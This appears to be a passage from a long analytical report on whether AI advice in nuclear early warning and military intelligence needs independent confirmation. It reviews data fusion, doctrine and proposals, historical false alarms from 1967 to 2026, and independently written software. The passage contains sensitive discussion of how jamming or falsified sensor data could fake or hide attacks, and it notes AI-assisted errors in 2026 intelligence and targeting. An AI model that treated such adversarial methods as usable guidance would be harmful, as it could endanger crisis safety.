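Russia has published nothing comparable to SI 534-16. The Soviet Union built infrared satellites to watch US missile fields and large radars to detect approaching warheads. By the usual account, commanders relied on radar to confirm a satellite alarm. The false alarm of 1983 fits that account, because radar never confirmed the missiles that the satellites reported, but it doesn't show what the rules required, because the officer on duty used his own judgment. Russia's published nuclear doctrine allows a nuclear response to "reliable data" about a ballistic missile launch against its territory, without defining "reliable".

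Confirmation also requires two working channels. For most of 2015 Russia had no early-warning satellites in service, because the last of the old ones had failed and the first replacement reached orbit only that November. A rule requiring both satellite infrared and radar detection would have prevented Russia from responding on warning during those months, unless the rule lapsed when a channel failed.

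China now has both kinds of sensor too, so it could require both to agree, but Richter and Tom judge that it probably doesn't. Chinese military writers emphasize reacting quickly, partly because a small nuclear force is easier to destroy in a first strike. Richter and Tom cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. The Chinese writers worried mainly about missed attacks, whereas US analysts worried more about false alarms. Richter and Tom also report that the head of an office in a Chinese missile-force research academy won praise for removing security measures that slowed command. When Chinese specialists do discuss false alarms, they mostly propose technical remedies, such as combining several radar scans before declaring a target.

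### How data fusion can hide a second source

Richter and Tom's most important argument for AI concerns data fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one assessment. Chinese researchers are training machine-learning systems to do this for ballistic missiles. Fusion smooths out noise in individual sensors, keeps working when one fails, and saves time. But once the readings are combined, an operator may no longer be able to tell which sensors support the assessment.

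A fused system can report an attack that only one sensor has detected. In the imaginary warning system used earlier, an ordinary infrared report multiplies the odds of an attack by 950. Suppose an unusually bright signal multiplies them by 100,000. If a radar that should have detected the missile doesn't, the odds are multiplied by about 0.05, which leaves a combined factor of about 5,000. If the designers set the alarm at 1,000, the screen will show a high-confidence warning of attack even though the radar detected nothing. A two-of-two rule would block this warning because it requires both sensors to detect the attack.

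If those numbers are accurate, the fused verdict is better. It accounts for the strength of each signal, which a simple vote does not, and it can identify an attack from two faint signals that would each be too weak alone. Fusion is risky when a sensor produces a strong signal that the designers did not foresee, perhaps because the sensor has failed in a new way or an intruder has altered its data. Separate verdicts limit how much one bad sensor can affect the result.

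Richter and Tom describe using one algorithm to assess only the infrared data and another to assess only the radar data, so that officers could see whether each had found a missile. The algorithms still wouldn't be fully independent. Falcone and colleagues note that real attacks are too rare to train such systems on, so developers will rely on simulations built from intelligence about enemy missiles. If both algorithms learned from the same mistaken intelligence, they could misjudge the same missile.

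The inference about China is much less certain than the argument about fusion. Richter and Tom write in their summary that China "likely lacks" dual phenomenology safeguards, but they concede in their conclusion that no outsider can judge this with high confidence. They rely largely on what Chinese journals discuss, and engineers publish algorithms far more readily than armed forces publish launch procedures. The same method might give the wrong answer for the United States. US software also combines sensor readings, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, reports that the Pentagon plans to develop technology for combining satellite, radar and other intelligence data. Work on fusion therefore doesn't show whether a country requires two sources. Better evidence would be signs that Chinese officers treat fused verdicts only as advice, or that separate assessments exist for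 each sensor type, but Richter and Tom found few such signs.

Combining infrared and radar also works poorly for detecting some weapons. Cruise missiles and bombers give off much less heat than a ballistic missile and don't follow a predictable arc, so a rule that required both kinds of evidence could block a response to a real attack by these weapons. Richter and Tom think China wants to detect them mainly to shoot them down, which requires less certainty than nuclear retaliation.

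### Commitments and proposals on AI

Official commitments on AI in nuclear command are mostly about who decides. In November 2024, China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, which Scharre and Depp (2026) call a valuable first step in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop said four of the five major nuclear powers had made similar political statements, but found no shared understanding of what the statements mean in practice. A president could read one AI-written assessment and then personally order a strike without violating any of these commitments.

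US law doesn't go much further. A provision of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action, and the validation of communications from command authorities, which means checking that an order is genuine. Congress didn't mention checking that a warning is true. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* covers the following year's act and lists provisions on missiles, bombers and costs, but none on AI.

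The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027 may bring a firmer rule. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses involving military AI. If its staff recorded which systems failed together, the records could begin to show how often this happens, which is the figure a corroboration rule most needs. By mid-October the full House had passed its own version of the bill, but the Senate's had cleared only the committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

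The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI for nuclear targeting. Bill text from Sen. Gillibrand's office (2026) is more relevant to crisis advice. Under it, the defence secretary would designate "high-consequence" applications, including AI used in nuclear command and AI that supports military decisions in time-sensitive operations.

Outside experts have begun to argue that human control is not a sufficient safeguard. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) questions what human control means when leaders rely on AI-generated assessments, or when events move too fast for them to do anything else. It proposes that every nuclear-armed state carry out fail-safe reviews, in which independent reviewers would periodically and comprehensively examine how nuclear systems might cause accidental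 or unauthorised use. Such a review could make a rule requiring independent confirmation of AI advice much more useful, because reviewers with access to secret systems could discover in peacetime that two supposedly separate channels depend on the same model.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists' workshop report recommends keeping AI out of launch authority. It also recommends comparing each proposed use of AI with alternatives that don't use AI, since a change of doctrine might give leaders more time at less risk.

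Agahi suggests using AI for verification itself. A system could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect unusual sensor behavior. Such a tool might catch many false alarms, but it would check the same infrared data that raised the alarm, so it would make that source more reliable without adding an independent one.

| Measure | Status | Human control | Independent confirmation of advice |
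|---|---|---|---|
| US–China statement, 2024 | Political commitment | Required for nuclear use | Not required |
| Section 1638, fiscal year 2025 | Law, as a statement of policy | Required to carry out the president's decision | Not required |
| Senate committee draft, fiscal year 2027 | Not yet law in mid-October 2026 | AI banned from the launch decision | None reported |
| Federation of American Scientists, 2025 | Expert proposal | Required | Not required |
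| Fail-safe reviews, 2026 | Expert proposal | Treated as insufficient alone | Independent reviewers, not channels |
| Decide under attack | Expert proposal | Required | Encouraged by allowing time for more evidence |

### Objections to a strict rule, and replies

Nuño and Standley explain that ground software for the satellites that detect nuclear explosions misses more real explosions if it waits for several sensors to agree. People who work on these satellites call this problem "the silent sensor syndrome". Nuño and Standley add that making up for it takes more sensors, which they suspect suits some suppliers, who help to write the requirements and also sell the equipment. A company that sells AI advisors would have a similar interest in a rule that requires three of them.

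Nuño and Standley also recall the morning of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Two radar operators tracked a large group of aircraft 137 miles out, tested their equipment, found no fault and reported what they had seen. Headquarters told them the aircraft were friendly. The report was correct, but it came from a single channel, and people who didn't expect an attack explained it away. A strict confirmation rule would give people a formal reason to dismiss such a report.

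Falcone and colleagues distinguish between false data that hide real missiles and false data that show nonexistent ones. They expect a major nuclear power to prefer hiding missiles, to shorten Washington's time to respond, and a terrorist group or lesser power to prefer faking them, to start a war between others. A two-of-two rule, which requires both warning channels to confirm an attack, makes an attack harder to fake but easier to hide, since an enemy can block a response by jamming either one. The country best able to jam a radar is also the one most likely to launch a real attack.

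That possibility could weaken deterrence, since an enemy who expected the rule to delay retaliation might think a first strike worth trying. The 2018 US *Nuclear Posture Review* justified keeping some forces ready for prompt launch on these grounds. The objection is strongest for a country that would lose most of its weapons by waiting. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations in which hundreds of US silo-based missiles survive a first strike, and missiles on submarines at sea would add to that number. A country with a smaller force that is easier to find has more reason to reject the rule.

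Retired Admiral James Winnefeld, who once led the command responsible for warning North America of attack, proposed "decide under attack" as a way to deter an attacker without rushing the president's decision. In the version that Falcone and colleagues defend, a president who receives a warning can order some or all nuclear forces to strike after a delay. The president might ready submarines and land-based missiles but keep bombers on the ground to avoid alarming the other side. During the delay, staff would look for more sensor data or proof that a warhead had landed. The president would cancel the order if the alarm proved false, but the forces would carry it out if the president died or lost contact.

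This reply removes much of the incentive for jamming, because delaying confirmation no longer prevents retaliation. But it also means that a missing cancellation allows a strike, whereas a missing message would stop one under a corroboration rule. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge the worst case, in which an enemy fakes an attack convincingly across several systems and then cuts communications. They answer that a mistaken strike is less likely because of the delay and because alternative links would still work if no attack had happened. Postponing the order itself until confirmation came would be safer, but it would no longer guarantee retaliation if the president were killed first. That guarantee is the main reason the delay is acceptable to people worried about deterrence.

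Lower thresholds are easier to justify for reversible steps, such as sending up bombers on a warning from one channel. The US military already does something similar when regional commanders act on fast, uncertain reports. But the other side can see many of these steps, and recalling a bomber doesn't undo the impression its take-off made in Moscow or Beijing. Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese colonel whom Richter and Tom cite, argued that raising the readiness of nuclear forces among all the major powers makes false alarms more likely.

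When sensors contradict each other, resolving the deadlock calls for a procedure agreed in advance, but no published rule sets one out. Under SI 534-16, if a participant in a warning conference doesn't respond, the caller announces "Nothing Heard" and moves on to the next. It also has Strategic Command take over if the command responsible for assessing an attack can't do so. Neither provision applies when both channels are working but disagree.

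Hayes does describe one part of such a procedure. Regional crews must immediately report any change in their equipment's status that lasts, or seems likely to last, more than two minutes, and managers track how much of the threat area each sensor network covers. With that information, officers can tell whether a radar that detected nothing was working and covering the relevant area. If it was, the lack of a detection is evidence against an attack. Otherwise it isn't evidence either way, unless several sensors fail together just as an alarm comes in, which might itself point to an attack. A rule for AI advice would need the same distinction. An advisor's finding of no threat should count against action if it has processed the relevant reports, but shouldn't count at all if it never received them.

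### Written rules and real crises

Warning crews get plenty of practice at dismissing harmless events. Hayes says the main US satellite warning base typically sees six to 20 missiles during a quiet shift, while recent wars have involved hundreds in a day. In the early 1980s, warning staff held many conferences to evaluate possible threats, and only six led to the next level of alert, a threat assessment conference. This screening evidently worked in ordinary conditions. No comparable figures are public for recent years, and the old ones can't show how the same people would handle a real attack, since none occurred.

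Training may not prepare warning crews for a surprise attack. Nuño and Standley, writing from experience of the US system, describe exercises that planners script months in advance and that usually begin with rising political tension. They say many crew members don't believe in a surprise attack at all. Such crews may demand more confirmation than the rules require, or find harmless explanations for two channels that agree. An enemy could make these reactions more likely by causing a series of false alarms beforehand. But Falcone and colleagues expect crews who have watched an automated system correctly report "no attack" for years to trust it too much when it finally reports an attack.

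The president's behavior is even harder to predict, because warning instructions govern only the staff who prepare the information. Nuño and Standley want commanders to run unannounced exercises that combine a simulated strike with cyberattacks and disinformation. Planners could add an AI advisor that contradicts the radar and see who waits, who asks for a third opinion and who goes ahead. The results would be better evidence of how people would behave than any written rule, although people may be more patient when they suspect an exercise than when they believe missiles are on the way.

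## False alarms and near misses, 1967 to 2026

Real false alarms are more reliable evidence than exercises of how people use a second source. In the best-documented US cases, computers displayed attacks that no satellite or radar had detected, and officers who could see the sensor data recognised the error within minutes. A second source helped much less when it didn't cover the relevant area or had the same weakness as the first.

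### Attacks that existed only on screens

On 9 November 1979, software for testing computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian headquarters that collects data from warning sensors, somehow fed a simulated full-scale Soviet missile attack into NORAD's live warning display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD could never reproduce the exact failure. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, it didn't look like a local fault because the same attack appeared at three other command centres. All four centres were showing the output of one computer system.

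Sensor data that reached the centres by a separate route exposed the error. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed on the fullest official account, which Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Jimmy Carter. Brown reported that officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed anomalies within 60 seconds. The warning satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars were also working and had detected none of the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles shown on NORAD's screen.

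Officials judged the attack false in under six minutes by Brown's account, and in eight according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. The Union of Concerned Scientists says instead that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Brown wrote within days and had access to secret records, but he was also defending a system that the Defense Department was responsible for.

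A corroboration rule would apply at the top of government, and only one story from these years reaches that level. Robert Gates, later the director of the CIA, wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took a call at three in the morning reporting 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, but waited for confirmation before waking him. A second call raised the number to 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski planned to telephone Carter, a third call reported that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive dates the story to November 1979, and Kimball (2019) to 3 June 1980. Gates blamed a military exercise tape, which fits November, but the hour of the call fits the June alarm, which began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington. An anecdote with an uncertain date is weak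 evidence, but this one suggests that a senior official might wait for a second source even with only minutes left.

The June alarm came from a faulty chip. To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent the other centres messages formatted as attack reports, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. On 28 May 1980 it caused Strategic Air Command's screen to show 2,020 missiles and the screen at the Pentagon's backup centre to show 9,000. The false numbers appeared for only about six seconds, so nobody acted.

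On 3 June the fault lasted longer. Strategic Air Command's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles and, soon after, 200. Its staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Strategic Air Command still ordered its crews to start their engines within two minutes, because its procedures called for this even when the data were doubtful. Twelve minutes after the first display, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and then 220 more that had supposedly already landed.

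Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, investigated the June alarms for the Senate. They found that the crews disbelieved the displays because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the screens at different centres did not match. The screens differed only because the chip happened to corrupt each message at random. If a fault had sent every centre the same believable number, the crews would have had much less reason to doubt it, as was the case with the November simulation.

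The crews recognised the error within minutes, but the alarm took 32 minutes to end. The Pentagon's duty officer called a higher-level conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. That conference automatically triggered survival measures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no attack. Publicly, officials said each June alert lasted three minutes, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Second false 'alert'*.

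NORAD's own screen received its data by another route, so it stayed correct and never showed the false missiles. The separation also hid the fault, because NORAD had no display of the messages it was sending to everyone else. Engineers then ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the cause, and on 6 June the error returned. A software change meant to catch it failed, and Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their planes again. It took 17 minutes to end that alert, although NORAD had immediately said it had no confidence in the displays.

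The military responded with something close to a corroboration rule. Before June 1980, Strategic Air Command's duty officer had orders to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack. Hart and Goldwater report that new instructions told the officer, under most conditions, to first compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also directed commanders not to move forces in response to computer-generated threat data unless sensor data confirmed the threat. The order covered even reversible steps such as starting engines. Brzezinski told Carter in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that the centres now had a permanently open telephone line to help them overrule a false display faster.

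Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war, because people had recognized that the data were false and prevented any irrevocable step. The GAO, the audit agency of Congress, testified in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgments can be true, since crews can start engines or launch aircraft too early without bringing a nuclear launch much closer. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead crews to ignore a real one.

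### When the second sensor had little to show

In the computer cases, working sensors had a clear view of where missiles would have been if the warnings had been real. In several other alarms, it was less clear what the second sensor could have seen.

On 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the US West Coast reported with "high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) described listening to the conference call and wondering how to use the four or five minutes that remained. The duty officer considered bringing in the defence secretary and the national security adviser, but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Waiting for the impact was an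 acceptable check because the missile appeared to be headed into the sea, but it would have been a terrible one for a missile headed for Washington.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system falsely reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Its infrared satellites watched US missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rocket's exhaust would stand out against dark space. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructed what probably went wrong. Near the autumn equinox, the satellite, the missile field in Montana and the sun briefly lined up, and high clouds reflected sunlight into the sensor. The four later reports came as other clouds caught the light. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was in charge of a bunker near Moscow that checked the system's warnings, reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with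 just five missiles and treated the alarm as false.

The radars' part in this decision is disputed. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* says Petrov decided partly because ground radars showed no sign of an attack. Physics Today adds that the radars would have picked up real missiles only minutes after the satellites did. Forden and colleagues explain the decision without mentioning what the radars showed that night, but by their figures the radars could give Soviet leaders up to 15 minutes of warning, and the satellites were meant to extend this to about 30. Missiles from Montana would therefore have stayed below the radar horizon for roughly the first 15 minutes. Public accounts don't establish whether Petrov decided before or after the radars could have helped.

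It is also unclear how close the alarm came to causing a war. Warnings may have gone automatically to the General Staff, whose officers seem to have been telephoning Petrov for information. Some specialists believe that Soviet leaders would have issued only a preliminary command in response to a warning alone, and would have launched missiles only after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If so, Petrov's judgment was one of several safeguards.

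The Soviet Union apparently responded by stationing another satellite over the Atlantic the following year. It also detected infrared light, but it observed the US missile fields from a very different angle, so the sun couldn't produce the same reflection in both satellites at once. A second sensor of the same type was a good remedy for this particular error because the error depended on the viewing angle.

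In January 1995 the roles of radar and satellite were reversed. Russian radars detected a rocket rising from an island off northern Norway. It was a Black Brant XII, which Norwegian and US scientists had launched to study the northern lights, but its speed, altitude and discarded stages resembled those of a submarine-launched US Trident missile. Forden and colleagues note that it was flying away from Russia, which should have been reassuring. But it was crossing the path that US land-based missiles would take to Moscow, so it could have been launched to blind the radars with high-altitude nuclear explosions at the start of an attack. Norway had told Moscow about the launch in advance, but the notice evidently didn't reach the radar crews.

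Russia's satellites were watching the US missile fields and would have detected a large launch within minutes. Western analysts think the lack of one persuaded Russian leaders that the rocket was harmless. This is a reasonable inference, but Russia has never released official details, so no record shows how much weight President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders gave to the satellites. The satellites also couldn't see the parts of the Atlantic and Pacific from which Tridents might come, so they couldn't help determine whether the rocket seen on radar was a Trident.

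Russian leaders reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes, until it was near its highest point, before ending the alert. By then the radar track alone may have been enough to show that it was not an attack. Forden and colleagues estimate that a Trident from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow less than ten minutes after radar first detected it. Waiting led to the right decision this time, but in a real attack it could have used up all the time available.

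Better satellites might even have made this alarm worse. A satellite that could see the Norwegian coast would probably have correctly confirmed that a rocket had just taken off. A similar problem arose in March 1980, when the Soviet Union launched four missiles from a submarine near the Kuril Islands during troop training. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, recorded that one missile's possible landing area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The missiles existed, so infrared and radar could both have detected them correctly. Dual phenomenology is good for confirming that something is in the air but much less reliable for establishing its purpose.

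### One cause behind several witnesses

On 23 May 1967, a huge burst of radio noise from the sun interfered with three early-warning radars, in Alaska, Greenland and England. US officers took it for Soviet jamming, which commanders of the time regarded as a possible act of war. Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues, in *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event*, explain that the sites failed together because all three radars operated at 440 megahertz and had the sun in view late that day. The radars stood thousands of miles apart and had separate crews and power supplies, but this did not protect them from the solar noise. In the terms of the common-cause model, the shared fraction of this kind of error was close to 100%, and another radar of the same design on the sunlit side of the Earth would probably have produced the same false alarm.

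Solar observatories provided the evidence that ended the 1967 alarm. The Air Force had begun solar forecasting only a few years earlier, but by then it had forecasters working inside NORAD's headquarters complex. They used the observatories' data to persuade senior officers that the sun was probably the cause, which took about ten minutes, according to National Geographic. The forecasters couldn't detect a missile or a jammer, so they had no direct way to judge whether an attack was under way, but they could test another explanation for what the radars were showing. A crisis team might get more from an AI advisor by asking it what else could have produced a warning than by asking it to confirm the warning.

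The details of the 1967 alarm are less certain than those of the 1979 and 1980 alarms. Air Force documents from the early 1980s mention a "near incident" without describing it. Knipp and colleagues reconstructed the rest from the memories of retired officers, some of whom co-wrote the paper, and from tributes to the head of the forecasting unit. They conclude that bombers were ready to take off but stayed on the ground.

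They also point out that the storm that caused the warning was disrupting radio communications, so bombers might have been difficult or impossible to recall once they had left. On most days, they could have been recalled.

Reports from human sources can share an origin that is much harder to trace than a solar storm. An Iraqi chemical engineer code-named "Curveball", who sought asylum in Germany in 1999, told German intelligence that Iraq had built mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. German officials passed his claims to the US Defense Intelligence Agency but gave American officers almost no direct access to him. The agency circulated about 100 reports based on his claims. Anyone who only counted these reports would have seen abundant support for the mobile laboratories, even though they all came from one man.

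Other informants seemed to confirm the story. When Secretary of State Colin Powell presented it to the United Nations Security Council in February 2003, he cited four human sources. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that at least two of the other three had serious problems. One later contradicted his earlier statement. Another was a defector whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled a fabricator in May 2002, but the agency failed to withdraw his report, and analysts kept citing it.

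Physical evidence contradicted Curveball's account. He had described trucks driving through one end of a building where satellite images showed a wall. Analysts suggested that the wall might be temporary or a deception. UN inspectors visited the site shortly before the invasion and found no sign of mobile laboratories. After the invasion, the CIA announced that two captured trailers matched his description, but US investigators later concluded that they had almost certainly been built to produce hydrogen for weather balloons. The CIA did not withdraw his reporting until 2004, after the invasion and about four years after the reporting first circulated.

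Curveball's claims would have passed a rule that required two sources and counted each informant as one. A stricter rule would have needed direct access to the main witness and a reliable way to remove a discredited report from every later assessment, and the analysts had neither. An AI system that summarises old intelligence also needs discredited reports to be removed. If a withdrawal notice never reaches the system, it may use the discredited report to confirm new ones.

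### The cost of waiting in October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on the afternoon of 6 October 1973, after moving large forces towards the front lines in plain view. Israeli military intelligence had explained these movements as an Egyptian exercise and Syrian defensive measures. Its senior officers believed that Egypt wouldn't go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria wouldn't go to war without Egypt, a theory known as "the Concept". The Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry, found that these officers had held to the theory while evidence against it accumulated.

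Israel's leaders had many warnings before Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973. Jordan's King Hussein warned Prime Minister Golda Meir in late September. In the first days of October, a junior intelligence officer, Binyamin Siman-Tov, wrote twice that the Egyptian exercise might be cover for an attack, but his superior didn't pass the assessments on. Soviet families then began leaving Egypt and Syria. The warning that finally persuaded Israel's leaders came from Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian official who was secretly working for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. It reached them only in the early hours of 6 October, less than half a day before the attack. Israel's army consisted mostly of reservists, and its plans assumed about 48 hours of warning. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

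The demand for stronger evidence in October 1973 was understandable. That spring, Israel had taken expensive precautions after warnings of an attack, and no attack came. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, had doubted those warnings, so by October he had a better record than the sources who predicted war.

Israel also had listening devices connected to Egyptian communication lines, which might have settled the question. According to the historian Uri Bar-Joseph, Zeira left them switched off during most of the crucial days, while senior leaders believed they were on. Zeira has defended his conduct. If Bar-Joseph is right, the leaders were reassured by the lack of warnings from devices that were switched off.

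More sources alone wouldn't have helped much, because the same small group of analysts interpreted all of them using the same theory. The Agranat Commission recommended that the Mossad and the foreign ministry have their own research staffs, so that separate groups of analysts would interpret the intelligence. The case also supports taking precautions on weaker evidence. Calling up reservists is costly and visible, but leaders can send them home again, and waiting lost Israel two days that it couldn't recover.

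### Two cases from the Iran war

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed in September that the report was false and that the military had already started to plan a response. An analyst had used an AI chatbot and misidentified the cargo. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) adds that forces were preparing to board the ship and military planes were in the air before anyone discovered the error. One of CNN's unnamed sources believed that the incident "almost started a war".

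Much less is public about this case than about the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Keating points out that CNN's account leaves open how the analyst used AI and how the error came to light. Someone may have checked shipping records, another agency may have objected, or the analyst may have noticed the mistake. How long the check took is also unknown. The incident is good evidence that one AI-assisted assessment can set forces in motion, but it doesn't show whether a second source stopped them.

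Because the report circulated widely, a commander who heard the same claim from two staffs might have thought that each had established it separately, as happened with Curveball. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a crisis simulation programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of the evidence behind it. Requiring confirmation would probably have done little harm, because a cargo ship moves slowly and staff could have looked for a manifest, a port record or a photograph while they followed it.

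The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war in late February 2026, did far more harm. Keating puts the death toll at more than 150, most of them children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120 children killed. The two figures may be compatible, since Keating's includes adults. The published findings point first to two older problems, although public discussion has often treated the strike as an AI error.

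One problem was outdated data. The US military had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility, and the target database still listed it as one after it had become an elementary school. The imagery was seven years old, according to a New York Times report cited by The Decoder. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. These reviews may have made the target seem better established, but they added no independent evidence if each reviewer relied on the same record.

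The other problem was that a note about the site never reached the commanders who approved the strike. In 2019, seven years earlier, an analyst had noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database. The Decoder takes this finding from a Los Angeles Times report on the US investigation. A second channel therefore existed and had come close to the right answer.

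AI's role is much less clear. The military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform that included Anthropic's Claude model. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, and Keating reports that the school was one of 1,000 targets struck that day. Neither reports evidence that the model chose the school or judged it to be a military site. The wrong database entry and the missed note could explain the strike even if people had selected every target by hand. AI may still have contributed by producing targets faster than staff could check them. US doctrine includes a step that tests the intelligence behind a target, but the step is optional, and it is unclear whether anyone carried it out.

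A second AI model reading the same database would also have found a naval facility. A recent image or a public map might have exposed the mistake. Some targeting specialists have proposed automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps and having people review any conflict. According to Keating, Palantir has changed its system to re-examine the underlying intelligence before it recommends a target. That change would help only if the system had access to information like the 2019 note.

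### Why the cases can't give a success rate

The table estimates what would have happened if a strict rule had required two separate sources before anyone acted. The results depend heavily on what counts as a separate source.

| Case | Other evidence at the time | Likely effect of a strict two-source rule |
|---|---|---|
| NORAD, November 1979 | Working satellites and radars had detected nothing | Blocks action |
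| NORAD, June 1980 | Working satellites and radars had detected nothing | Blocks action, including the bomber alert |
| Soviet satellite alarm, 1983 | Radars couldn't yet have seen real missiles | Blocks action, at first only for lack of data |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Satellites covered US missile fields but not the oceans | Blocks action, but could also block a response to a real submarine attack |
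| Solar storm, 1967 | Solar observatories had seen the flare | Permits action if each radar counts as a source |
| Curveball | Satellite images contradicted part of his story | Permits action if each informant counts as a source |
| Israel, October 1973 | Listening devices may have been switched off | Delays mobilisation |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Not public | Unknown |
| Minab, 2026 | A 2019 note that commanders never saw | Permits action if each review of the database counts as a source |

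This table can't provide a reliable success rate, because how the cases ended affected whether they became known. Curveball and the 1973 war led to official inquiries because they were disasters. Inquiries seldom follow when an intelligence service discards a false rumour or mobilises in time to discourage an attack, so the table probably omits cases in which a rule prevented trouble. It also omits failures that officials managed to hide. Omitting successes lowers the estimated rate, while omitting failures raises it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

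Secrecy distorts the sample further. The satellite alarm of 1983 stayed secret until the early 1990s, and a full account of the 1967 alarm appeared only in 2016. Most of the detailed records are American, so researchers can learn little from them about how Russian or Chinese crews handle contradictory evidence. The sample also has no false alarm that led to nuclear war, because none has, and if one had, researchers might not have survived to study it.

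A complete log would be better evidence, and the United States has published part of one. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences from January 1979 to June 1980, and another 147 on detections that might have threatened North America. Only four events in that period, including the two computer faults, led to the next level of alert, and none led to the conference that would have included the president. However, 147 conferences without a serious failure are statistically consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2%, or roughly two failures a year at that pace. The conference that includes the president had never met in earlier years either, which suggests a much lower rate, but Hart and Goldwater gave no count of the smaller conferences in those years.

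The log also did not include the kind of error that caused the two most serious alarms. NORAD's staff told the senators that computers or communications equipment sent false information perhaps two or three times a year. They could only estimate, because NORAD had kept no record of such errors before June 1980. No public record shows how often AI-assisted intelligence reports are false, or how often a second source reveals the mistake.

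## Experiments with independently written software

Software engineers can count how often separately written programs make the same error, which nobody has done for warning crews or intelligence analysts. They run the programs on the same inputs and record every input on which more than one is wrong. In the best-known experiment, which used a simplified missile-defence task, programs failed together about ten times as often as they would have by chance.

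### The promise of N-version programming

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. All the versions run on every input, and the system uses the majority's output. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) proposed the method in the late 1970s as the software counterpart to spare hardware. A spare chip is useful because two chips rarely wear out at the same moment. A copy of a program contains the same mistakes as the original, but a program written by someone else might not.

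Much of the appeal of writing several versions of a program independently was that it could reduce testing. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that engineers need about 46,000 tests without a failure to be 99% confident that a program fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Each tenfold improvement takes ten times as many tests. If versions failed independently, engineers could demonstrate high reliability with far fewer. Salako and Strigini give the example of a safety system that works as long as any one of its three programs works. If each program fails once in 100 demands, which takes relatively few tests to demonstrate, all three would fail together once in a million demands.

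Avizienis described the idea that separate work would make such joint errors unlikely as the method's "fundamental conjecture". Knight and Leveson later quoted the phrase in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. "Unlikely" is too vague to test, but some engineers were already making the testable assumption that the errors were statistically independent.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

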